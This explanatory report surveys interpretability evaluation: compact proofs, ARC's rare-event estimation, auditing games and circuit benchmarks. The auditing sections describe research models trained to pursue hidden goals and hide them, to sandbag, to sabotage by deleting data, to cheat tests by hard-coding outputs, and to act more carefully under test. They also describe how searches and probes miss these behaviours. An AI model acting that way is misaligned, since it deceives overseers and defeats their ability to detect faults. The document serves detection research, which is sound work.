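Running a model shows only how it behaves on inputs that somebody has tried. Two research programmes try to overcome this limit by calculating facts about a network's behaviour from its weights, one producing guarantees and the other estimates. Both assume that people who understand a network should be able to establish such facts with less computation than running it on enough inputs would take. For example, someone who knows that a program ignores the last three digits of an account number needs to test only one account in a thousand. The computation saved measures understanding in a way that doesn't depend on how convincing anyone finds the explanation.

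### Compact proofs

A developer could prove how accurate a network is by running it on every possible input. This brute-force proof takes no understanding, and for any realistic network it would never finish. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use explanations to shorten the proof. They write a program called a verifier, which takes the network's weights $\theta$ and an explanation $\pi$ and returns a number that is never higher than the true accuracy:

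$$V(\theta, \pi) \le \text{accuracy}(\theta)$$

This condition must hold even if the explanation is false, so a developer gains nothing by writing "this network is 99% accurate" into $\pi$. A verifier that always returns 0 meets the condition, and so does brute force. A good explanation lets the verifier return a number close to the true accuracy much faster than brute force.

For any part of the network that the explanation doesn't cover, the verifier assumes the part contributes whichever value would hurt the network's performance most. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. It prevents a developer from raising the score by choosing a less damaging ablation.

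They tried this on 151 tiny language-model-style networks, each with one attention head and no neurons. The networks read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, and on average the networks were right on 99.92% of them. The attention head gives larger numbers more weight, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and copies the numbers it attends to. Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into 102 proof strategies, some of which used more of it than others:

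| Proof | What it takes from the explanation | Guaranteed accuracy (%) | Arithmetic operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 99.92 | $2^{47}$ | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | The network splits into three paths, and the order of the numbers barely matters | 95.3 | $2^{25}$ | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | Also, attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to | 70.2 | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
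| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | The same, but with a cruder way of adding up quantities that barely vary | 34.9 | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |

The cubic proof relies on the fact that if one of these networks is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on sequences that mix them. The verifier can then check combinations of three numbers instead of four, and by reusing some earlier results it needs about 4 million times less arithmetic than brute force. The last column counts the free quantities that someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour if the explanation's assumptions were correct. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer of these quantities. The bounds were also tighter for networks that fitted the explanation better, even when the proofs were equally long.

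The shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees mainly because worst-case errors add up. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points, and 100 unexplained contributions each add or subtract 0.1. If they are independent, their sum will usually be within a point or two of zero, and the network will almost never be wrong. But a proof that doesn't establish how they combine has to allow for a total of 10, so it can't guarantee that the answer is right. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, their bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short, readable explanation for why such errors don't accumulate. If so, the problem will get worse in deeper networks.

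### Two explanations of the same networks

Gross and colleagues concede that their proofs taught them nothing really new about the networks. In a second case, a failed proof exposed a gap in two published explanations.

The networks had one layer of neurons and had learned to combine the elements of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third. In the main example, the members are the 120 ways of shuffling five objects. Given shuffles $x$ and $y$, the network must output the single shuffle $z$ that has the same effect as applying both.

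In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks turn each shuffle into a matrix, multiply the two matrices, and choose the answer whose matrix matches the product. In 2024, Stander and colleagues proposed that the same networks find the answer by elimination. On their account, one neuron might correspond to all the shuffles that move object 2 to place 4. It stays near zero if the combined shuffle is one of them, and otherwise it raises the scores of the answers that aren't.

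Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not worked out how the neurons combine. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained the neurons' part in the multiplication. Stander and colleagues' account fitted many possible sets of weights, including some that would make a network perform badly.

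Both teams had missed a small set of vectors, $\mathcal{B}$, built into the weights. For shuffles of five objects, a typical set is five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, and each shuffle's matrix moves these points onto one another. The network has at least one neuron for every pair of points, and together they give each possible answer $z$ a score:

$$f(z \mid x, y) = -\sum_{b,\, b' \in \mathcal{B}} b^\top \rho(x^{-1} z\, y^{-1})\, b' \;\text{ReLU}\big[a^\top (b - b')\big]$$

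Here $\rho(g)$ is the matrix for shuffle $g$, $x^{-1}$ is the shuffle that undoes $x$, and $a$ is a fixed vector. The score depends on $x$, $y$ and $z$ only through $x^{-1} z\, y^{-1}$. For the right answer, this combination leaves every object in place, so the right answer gets the same score on every question. The wrong answers also get the same set of scores on every question. An ideal network of this kind that gets one question right therefore gets all 14,400 right.

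Two kinds of four-dimensional matrix can represent these shuffles, and the earlier researchers were puzzled that networks learn one far more often than the other. The vectors also explained this difference, because the common kind needs only 5 vectors, and so 25 neurons, while the rare kind needs 10 vectors and 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues then built a verifier that works in four steps:

1. It uses the explanation to build an ideal version of the network.
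2. It calculates the margin by which the right answer beats every wrong one in the ideal version, which takes a single run.
3. It calculates the most by which the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones.
4. It counts the questions on which the margin is larger than that difference. The real network must get these right.

On 100 networks, this took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The advantage grows with the size of the group. The verifier guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, and for most of the others it guaranteed nothing. Wu and colleagues got no useful bound from the earlier explanations alone, and a verifier based on the process of elimination returned a bound of 0% for every network.

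Many of the networks without a good bound did not fit the new explanation. In some, the vector $a$ differed from neuron to neuron, and in others some pairs of points had no neuron. When Wu and colleagues excluded these networks, the average bound on the remaining 55 was 91.7%. All 100 networks matched the earlier descriptions of individual neurons, so no one could have told from those descriptions that the networks worked in different ways.

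Experiments on the networks had not settled the matter either. Stander and colleagues had tested their account by changing the networks' internals and observing the effects. Wu and colleagues repeated those tests on a network that the account could not fit, and the results still appeared to support it. For these networks, the proofs were a more demanding test than the experiments.

A failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation, because whoever translates the informal explanation into a verifier may make the verifier more pessimistic than it needs to be. Wu and colleagues accept that they may have done this with the process of elimination. A tight bound is much stronger evidence for an explanation, though another explanation might support an equally tight bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs partly because they reward both accuracy and simplicity,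 whatever method produced the explanation.

The bigger obstacle for a developer is that a proof needs exact definitions of the inputs and the right answer. "The largest of four numbers" is easy to define, but nobody can write down every payment request that the bank's model M might receive, or say precisely which ones call for confirmation. Even if someone could, a guarantee of 99.9% accuracy would still allow a disaster on one request in a thousand.

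### Estimating rare events

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with arguments about what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, is trying to use such arguments to estimate how often a model will do something catastrophic, even when this is too rare to turn up in testing.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose a detector classifies an output as catastrophic only if three things are true of it, each of which happens on one input in a million. If an analysis of the model shows that the three are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

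$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}$$

A tester would need about $10^{18}$ random inputs to see such an event once. With about 3 million inputs, the tester could estimate the three probabilities separately, but would see only about one case of each event. With 100 million inputs per event, the tester would see about 100 cases of each, and the final estimate would typically be within 20% of the truth.

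The estimate holds only if the three events are independent. If all three occurred together on one input in a trillion, a catastrophe would be a million times more likely than estimated, and 300 million samples would almost certainly not include such an input. Evidence for independence therefore has to come from knowledge of how the model works.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's research now centres on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Under this conjecture, for any network architecture, some method can estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation, given a suitable explanation of that particular network.

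More precisely, for every architecture $M$ there is an estimator $G$, and for every set of weights $\theta$ there is an explanation $\pi$, not much longer than the weights, that together meet three conditions for every tolerance $\varepsilon$. The estimator must take no longer than about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network. It must be "mechanistic". And its error must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\big]$$

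The right-hand side is the expected squared error of an average of $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, for example, the estimator must be at least as accurate as an average of 10,000 samples.

The input is split into a context $c$ and a remainder $x$ so that the explanation can't just state the answer. Without the context, the explanation could be "the average output is 0.49", and the estimator could repeat it. The split requires the explanation to be fixed before $c$ is drawn at random, and the estimator must then give the average output for that $c$. If $c$ is 100 random bits, there are about $10^{30}$ possible averages, too many for an explanation of limited length to list.

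ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimator must never assume that a network behaves on unexamined inputs as it does on examined ones. Suppose the estimator runs a network on 100 of its $2^n$ possible inputs and the output is 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. If the explanation gives no reason to expect anything but 0 elsewhere, a mechanistic estimator must estimate $100/2^n$, which is nearly 0 when $n$ is large. This seemingly perverse requirement guards against a model that behaves well on test inputs because they are tests.

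The argument for the conjecture is that large regularities have reasons. Suppose a simple analysis of a circuit with 100 input bits suggests that it outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. A tester would need about 10,000 samples to notice the gap, yet it is too big to be a coincidence. Perhaps parts of the circuit are correlated because they share inputs, which an explanation can describe. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, in which case the explanation can include this fact and the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations of those bits.

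Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm this well, studying the finished weights would reveal no more than running the network. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the programme in 2026, proposes to avoid the problem by watching training and recording each piece of structure as it forms. Building the explanation could take as much computation as training the model. It would also require access to the training run, so an outside examiner who received only the finished weights could not use this method.

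### Success with random networks

ARC's clearest success is with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of networks with random weights on random inputs, without running the networks.

The method calculates the statistics of the activations one layer at a time. For example, if the input to a neuron follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, its average output after ReLU is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\sigma$. This calculation requires no samples. The activations don't follow a bell curve exactly, so the method also tracks quantities called cumulants. The first two orders are the means and the covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a bell curve. Tracking more of them gives better estimates but takes more computation.

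For networks of fixed depth and large width $n$, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that a version of their method can match the accuracy of sampling with about $n$ times less computation, at least when the required error is small. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, while the experiments mostly used ReLU. In networks with 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions needed about 1,000 times less arithmetic than sampling. With four hidden layers, they needed 10 to 100 times less, and in some cases the reduction was more than 100 times.

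The method also did well on rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,700 runs of a four-layer network, it could estimate a probability of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. A tester who ran the network 5,700 times would probably never see such an event, and their estimate would on average be less accurate than always guessing zero.

These savings are in arithmetic operations, not time. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says the method is often slower than sampling in practice, because nobody has seriously tried to optimise the code. Depth is a more basic problem, since the most detailed version did worse than sampling at this width with eight hidden layers. In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a platform for programming contests, opened a competition with at least $100,000 in prizes for better methods, starting with random networks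 of eight layers.

### Trained networks are much harder

The method works on random networks because their activations stay close to a bell curve. Training can make particular higher-order correlations important, and there are far too many higher-order correlations to track them all, so an explanation would have to identify the important ones.

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, shows that this work is still at an early stage. It is a collection of tiny trained networks, including some that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The simplest of these has 10 weights and reads two numbers. Its output follows a different linear formula in each region of the input, and in two regions the formulas weigh the two numbers almost equally, to within about one part in $2^{11}$. From this, the researchers calculated that the network should be wrong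 about once in $2\pi \times 2^{11} \approx 13{,}000$ cases, which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

The researchers used a method called surprise accounting to decide whether they fully understood this network. Each check that was equally likely to pass or fail adds one bit of surprise, and any unexplained part of the network's performance adds more. An explanation is complete if the total does not exceed the bits of selection that training applied to the weights. The researchers counted 14 bits for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparisons between the formulas, and 22 for the two near-equalities. They think the total of 40 bits plausibly matches what training had to select.

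ARC more or less understands a network with 32 weights, and can estimate its accuracy about as efficiently as sampling does. For a network with 432 weights and 95.3% accuracy, ARC worked out what 5 of the 16 neurons do and built a better network by hand using the same idea, but couldn't use this knowledge to estimate the original network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling. ARC says that doing so for most of the larger networks in the collection, which have at most 1,408 weights, would be a major research breakthrough.

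Work in 2025 made partial progress on networks with two layers of weights, only the second of them trained. But according to the 2026 account of the programme, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem involving structure of this kind, and continued failure would be a "huge red flag". As of November 2026, ARC's blog listed no newer result on trained networks. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that good explanations very likely exist for everything neural networks do. He puts the chance that finding them is tractable below 50%, and the chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

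### Explanations that nobody can read

Even if the programme succeeds, ARC expects that an explanation of a large network could be as big and as incomprehensible as the network itself. A developer might then have an excellent estimate of how often its model will fail but no employee who could explain why, so it is debatable whether the developer would understand its model.

ARC replies that the explanation is meant for an algorithm, which uses it to produce the estimate, and not for people to read. In *AlgZoo*, ARC calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic but "perhaps not" interpretability. The explanation only has to be useful. Christiano hopes that it would predict when a model's behaviour will deteriorate on new kinds of input, for instance because the model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Developers could then train the model to lower its estimated chance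 of causing a catastrophe.

By Strevens's standard, this is not understanding, because nobody grasps the explanation. Ylikoski's standard is more favourable, because a developer with a reliable estimator could predict the model's behaviour, control it, and find out what would happen if some weights were different. An examiner who cares mainly about safety has good reason to accept these abilities, and Hubinger's method-agnostic standard would allow it. But the examiner should credit the developer with them only after seeing them demonstrated.

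Estimates are harder for an examiner to check than proofs. A compact proof is valid even if its explanation is false or unreadable, so the examiner only has to trust the verifier. ARC's principle doesn't require the explanation to be checkable, and a false explanation could lead to a badly wrong estimate. An examiner could compare the estimates with failure rates measured by sampling, if the failures are common enough to count. ARC suggests a similar test that adds noise to a network's weights many times and measures the estimator's average error across the altered versions. Neither test can directly confirm an estimate as small as $10^{-18}$.

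An explanation that people cannot read also helps only with questions somebody has thought to ask. To estimate how often M will cause a catastrophe, the developer must define a catastrophe precisely enough for a computer to recognise one. An engineer who can read an explanation of M might notice by chance that M treats test prompts differently, whereas a developer who receives only the estimate would have to suspect this before checking for it.

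## Finding problems planted in a model

Auditing games test whether people can find a problem that nobody has described to them. One team trains a hidden fault or goal into a model. A second team searches for it in a fixed time and with a specified kind of access, such as a chat window, the weights or the training data. It then reports what it thinks is wrong, and a judge compares the report with what the first team planted.

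When developers search an ordinary model and find nothing, they can't tell whether the model is sound or the search was poor. In an auditing game, the judge knows which problems were planted and can check whether the searchers missed them. Searchers who call every model faulty would never miss a fault, so a good game includes harmless models and counts false alarms. The judge also has to decide how exact an answer must be, and what to do if the searchers find a real problem that nobody planted.

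### Early tests on image classifiers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 faults, called trojans, in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Each trojan made the network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger appeared. Four triggers were small pictures pasted into the image, four were visual styles such as wood grain, and four were ordinary objects. For example, the network labelled about 31% of images containing a fork as cicadas. Testing reveals a fault like this only if the test images include the trigger.

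The searchers were 1,000 members of the public. They looked at images that one of nine interpretability methods had generated to show what sets off the wrong answer, then picked the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and people using the best single method were right 49% of the time. A group that saw the images from all nine methods did slightly better, and no method reliably revealed the style triggers. Casper and colleagues also tested 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image that influence the output. Even on images that contained the trigger, most of these tools were little or no better than a simple edge detector at locating it.

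*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up contest that produced a new record on the same faults. Entrants also had to identify four secret triggers, all ordinary objects, and two of the five entries identified all four. Both compared the faulty network with a clean one, but a developer looking for a fault that nobody planted has no clean copy to compare.

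### A hidden goal in a language model

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic asked four teams of people to find a language model's hidden goal. This was the model that put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that its grading system supposedly liked chocolate. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, recount how Marks and colleagues made it:

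1. They trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training.
2. They trained it to exploit most of these biases, using example answers and then reinforcement learning. They kept a few biases out of this stage to check whether the model had learned the general goal of pleasing reward models or only a list of habits.
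3. They trained it to resist attempts to make it reveal the goal.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams had to find the goal that connected the model's biases, and three succeeded. Marks and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but they also got the model to reveal something about the biases by having it write the user's next message, which worked in 1.2% of attempts, or complete a description of an assistant behaving strangely, which worked in 11.4%.

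Neither trick worked on a replica that Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues made from Llama 3.3 70B, once they had trained it to hide its goal. An SAE trained on the original Llama had one promising feature, which was active when the replica recommended films, told users to vote or quoted a country's population, all ways of exploiting the supposed biases. But the feature was also active on text about chemistry, and nobody has tested whether it would have led a team to the goal.

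People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes an AI agent that can start afresh each time. It solved the same game in 13% of runs, often failing because it fixed on an early hypothesis. When additional software pooled the findings of many runs, the success rate rose to 42%. If ten runs were independent, at least one would succeed about 75% of the time, but someone would still have to identify the correct answer.

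Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to the agent's successes. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so its scores may be too high. Another agent, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

### AuditBench

A single hidden goal is not enough for comparing auditing tools. AuditBench has 56 models, all made from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. Of the four models with each behaviour, two learned it from transcripts that show it and two from documents that describe it. In each pair, one model was trained more strongly not to confess.

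The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. In each run it wrote up to about 25,000 tokens of investigation, then made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on every model with each set of tools. These are some of the average success rates:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses activations | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
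| None | No | 35.5 |
| Raw text for the model to continue | No | 58.0 |
| Messages that the model writes as if it were the user | No | 53.2 |
| Answers whose opening words are chosen in advance | No | 51.6 |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated red-teaming tool | No | 30.9 |
| Activations pushed towards honesty | Yes | 22.3 |

The three best tools used a helper model to write 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, its success rate was about 35%, no better than with chat alone.

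The five tools that use activations helped only on the easier models. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but changed it by less than a point on models that had learned from transcripts and had the same training. With the stronger training, they lowered success by 3.5 points on the document models and 3.8 on the transcript models. The four groups are equally large, so these tools made almost no difference overall. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

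Some individual results were clearly better than these averages. On the easiest version of the model that was sceptical of laws regulating AI, the investigator identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 8 with an SAE and in 14 with an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations. But the investigator identified it in 15 runs with each of two tools that don't use activations.

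AuditBench has no harmless models and doesn't penalise wrong guesses. An investigator that names ten suspicions, nine of them false, gets full marks, whereas a developer would have to look into all ten.

### Why a good tool may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the tools without the investigator. In one test, a judge that knew the hidden behaviour decided whether a tool's output pointed to it. Some tools did well on such tests but didn't help the investigator. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

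Investigators often ignore a tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without the helper model, the investigator never used it.

A tool can also draw attention away from better methods. With Petri's summaries, the investigator identified a model's excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but identified a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. In runs where it read the summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone, and many of those questions followed up on the summaries. Steering towards honesty hurt the results more, because the steered models reported faults they didn't have.

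The last explanation is that someone who already knows the answer can recognise evidence more easily. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the expected test results. An SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which a judge could easily connect with the cheating. The investigator saw the same features but asked general questions about puzzles.

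A more capable investigator might use the tools better. Even so, a developer that reports only how well its tool scores in isolation has not shown that anyone at the company can use it to find a problem.

### Games with harmless models

People can also fail to use a good tool, as a game run by the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic showed. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave five models to a team of three or four searchers. Two were sandbagging, meaning they did worse on some tests than they could have. The other three were harmless, but two of those had odd habits likely to arouse suspicion, such as overusing double negatives.

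The searchers had 160 person-hours to question the models and examine their activations, then another 80 in which they could also train the models. To win, they had to estimate at least a 90% chance of sandbagging for each sandbagger and at most 50% for each harmless model. They also had to support every accusation with evidence that a referee found clear.

After the first phase, they were right about one of the five models, a sandbagger. They suspected all three harmless models and wrote that only Cedar, the other sandbagger, was fit for deployment. After the second phase, they were right about two. They had caught Cedar and cleared one harmless model, but had withdrawn their correct verdict on the first sandbagger. Someone who had called all five models harmless would have been right about three.

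In the first phase, probes for deception would have given somewhat better answers than the searchers did. The searchers had the probes but didn't trust them enough to rely on them, partly because the harmless models' odd habits set them off. Training a model on a single correct answer to a test question worked better. It restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, although the team ran out of time to try it on one before the game ended. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so a developer could use it to remove sandbagging without knowing which models had been doing it.

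Anthropic had a better result when it tested its own procedure for auditing models before release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model. A researcher who does this job in real audits then had two hours to review the results, and classified all five correctly.

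The agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged clear sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but this evidence was lost in the averages. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. The test was also fairly easy, because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. In one transcript, a saboteur's reasoning mentions its "actual hidden goal".

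### What a perfect score is worth

Suppose a search misses a fraction $m$ of all problems of some kind. If the planted problems are a random sample of that kind, the chance of finding all ten is $(1-m)^{10}$. The highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-m)^{10} = 0.05, \qquad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

A search that found ten planted problems out of ten could therefore still miss about a quarter of them in the long run. Smaller games say even less:

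| Planted problems, all found | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The first row corresponds to Anthropic's three saboteurs. For the agent that found 7 of 10 behaviours, the same method gives an upper limit of 61% on the miss rate. The same applies to false alarms, so a team that correctly clears ten harmless models may still wrongly flag up to 26% of harmless models in general. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the ten models in their practice and final games were too few for any statistical guarantee.

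Repeating a game doesn't make up for having few planted behaviours. AuditBench has 56 models and 16 runs on each, but only 14 different behaviours. An investigator that found all 14 every time could still miss up to 19% of similar behaviours (at 95% confidence), and more runs on the same 14 wouldn't lower that figure.

The miss rate determines how reassuring an empty search is. Suppose the bank's engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that the retrained model, M2, still has a mechanism that makes it more careful under test. The engineer searches for it and finds nothing. If the search misses 26% of such mechanisms and never raises a false alarm, the chance that M2 has one falls to

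$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.26}{0.2 \times 0.26 + 0.8} \approx 6\%$$

If the search misses 64.5%, as AuditBench's investigator did with chat alone, the chance falls only to 14%.

### Whether planted problems resemble real ones

These figures apply only to problems like those the researchers planted. Casper and colleagues warned in 2023 that trojans may be much easier to find than ordinary faults, because planting one tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the wrong answer. Sheshadri and colleagues have a similar worry about AuditBench, because training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its activations, while a fault that arises in ordinary training may be more spread out.

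Planted problems can also be harder to find than real ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to sandbag directly, so the models never had to reason about it in writing. A model that sandbagged as part of a plan might reveal the plan in its chain of thought.

How researchers plant a behaviour affects how easily it can be found. Averaged over all the tools, AuditBench's investigator succeeded on 51.3% of runs with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which group is more like a frontier model with a fault that arose without being planted. The best available comparison is discouraging, because Anthropic's audits had a good record with planted saboteurs but still missed the kind of misalignment that Claude Mythos 5 later showed.

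### Whether searchers need to look inside

The evidence is mixed on whether a developer needs interpretability to find planted problems or can just ask better questions. AuditBench's best tools don't use the model's activations. In other games, however, interpretability was key for Anthropic's agent, and the only promising lead on the Llama replica came from an SAE. In the sandbagging game, questioning failed, probes did somewhat better, and training the models worked best. Questioning seems to work when a behaviour shows up in ordinary answers or the model has not learned to conceal it well.

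Hubinger's standard accepts any method of finding the problem, but the method affects what the developer can claim to know. An investigator who discovers by questioning a model that it praises only Anthropic's researchers has learned how the model behaves, but still can't say which parts of the model produce the praise.

### Tools and the people who use them

Hubinger objected that auditing games evaluate interpretability tools, not how well anyone understands a particular model. A company could win every game with planted faults and still know almost nothing about the model it is about to release. He allowed that the games could be part of an evaluation, as a way to show that a tool is robust.

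An engineer who says that M2 has no test-detecting mechanism needs to show that the same search works on models where the answer is already known. Finding the mechanism in M would be only one success, and an auditing game can provide many more. A record of successes doesn't prove the claim about M2, but without one an examiner has little reason to believe it.

The engineer can bring the game closer to M2 by playing it with copies of M2. A colleague could plant different test-detecting mechanisms in some copies, give others harmless new behaviours, and hand them all over unlabelled. This would test both the engineer and the tools on models with M2's architecture and most of its weights. The engineer would then have to run the same search on M2 itself and explain whatever they found.

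## Checking the measures themselves

Auditing games test whether searchers can find planted problems. Circuit scores, feature scores and probes need checks too, because a measure can give convincing results that have little to do with how a network works. Neuroscientists tried their standard methods, including ablation, on an old microprocessor whose design is fully documented. The methods produced plausible accounts that did not explain how the chip works.

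A measure should pass four checks before anyone relies on it. It should give the right answer on networks built to contain a particular mechanism, and find nothing in networks that haven't learned anything. It should rate the right explanation higher than others that seem to fit. And it should predict something that its designers didn't tune it to predict.

### Networks with known answers

Researchers can build a network with a known mechanism by compiling it or by training it. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind released in 2023, turns a short program directly into a network's weights. Miller and colleagues used it to compile the tiny networks in their study of ablation methods. InterpBench instead trains each network to give the right outputs and to react as a given program would when someone replaces one of its intermediate results. Training makes the weights look more like those of an ordinary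 network.

For *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a network in a similar way to do the indirect-object (IOI) task. Each circuit-finding method scores every connection in this network by importance, and the method's AUROC measures how well those scores separate the connections in the true circuit from the rest.

Nobody knows the true circuits of ordinary language models, so there MIB falls back on faithfulness. The researchers build circuits of many sizes by keeping the highest-scoring connections. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the connections, then

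$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\, dk$$

CPR (circuit performance ratio) is the average faithfulness over all circuit sizes, and CMD (circuit-model distance) is the average distance from perfect faithfulness. If circuits of every size scored 130%, CPR would be 1.3 and CMD would be 0.3. CPR suits a developer who wants to find the parts that help a model do a task, while CMD suits one who wants to explain everything the model does on the task, including its mistakes. Circuits with under 10% of the connections count for only a tenth of either average, although they are the ones a person might hope to understand.

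| Method | How it scores connections | Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small on IOI, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations version | Careful gradient estimate | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP with mean ablation | Quick gradient estimate | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| UGS | Learns which connections to keep | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| EAP with patching | Quick gradient estimate | 0.73 | 0.03 |
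| EAP-IG, inputs version | Careful gradient estimate | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | Compares activations without changing any | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Random scores | None | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching | Patches each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Exact patching found the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small but did worse than random scores on the artificial network, where the correct circuit is known. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and it tests connections one at a time, so it may misjudge connections that matter only in combination. EAP with mean ablation came second on the artificial network but far behind on GPT-2. One possible explanation is that a faithful circuit isn't necessarily the right one, as with the misranked circuits described earlier. Another is that the artificial network is a poor guide to which methods work on GPT-2.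 Results from one such network aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

The inputs version of EAP-IG had the best average over all models and tasks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition that used MIB. The strongest entries in that competition averaged the scores of several methods, or dropped connections whose effect changed sign between samples of prompts.

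MIB also tests whether methods can find a single step of a proposed algorithm in a model's activations. For two-digit addition, one such step is carrying the one. Someone who adds 17 and 25 by hand carries a 1, and someone who adds 30 and 47 carries nothing. If the algorithm adds 17 and 25 but takes its carry from 30 + 47, it gives 32 instead of 42. The researcher makes the same swap in the model, by patching the activations that supposedly hold the carry, and checks whether the model also answers 32. Over a set $D$ of such pairs,

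$$\text{interchange accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,\,c) \in D} \mathbb{1}\big[\, N_{c}(b) = A_{c}(b) \,\big]$$

where $A_c(b)$ is the algorithm's answer to question $b$ with one step taken from question $c$, $N_c(b)$ is the network's answer after the matching patch, and the bracket counts 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't.

The best method overall was distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the directions in activation space that maximise this accuracy. Features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than the layer's individual activations. No method found the carry in Gemma 2, where results were at chance, and the best score on Llama 3.1 was 65%. These models may not carry at all, or they may carry in a way that the methods can't detect. A low score doesn't show which is true, because the researchers proposed the algorithm but did not build it into the models.

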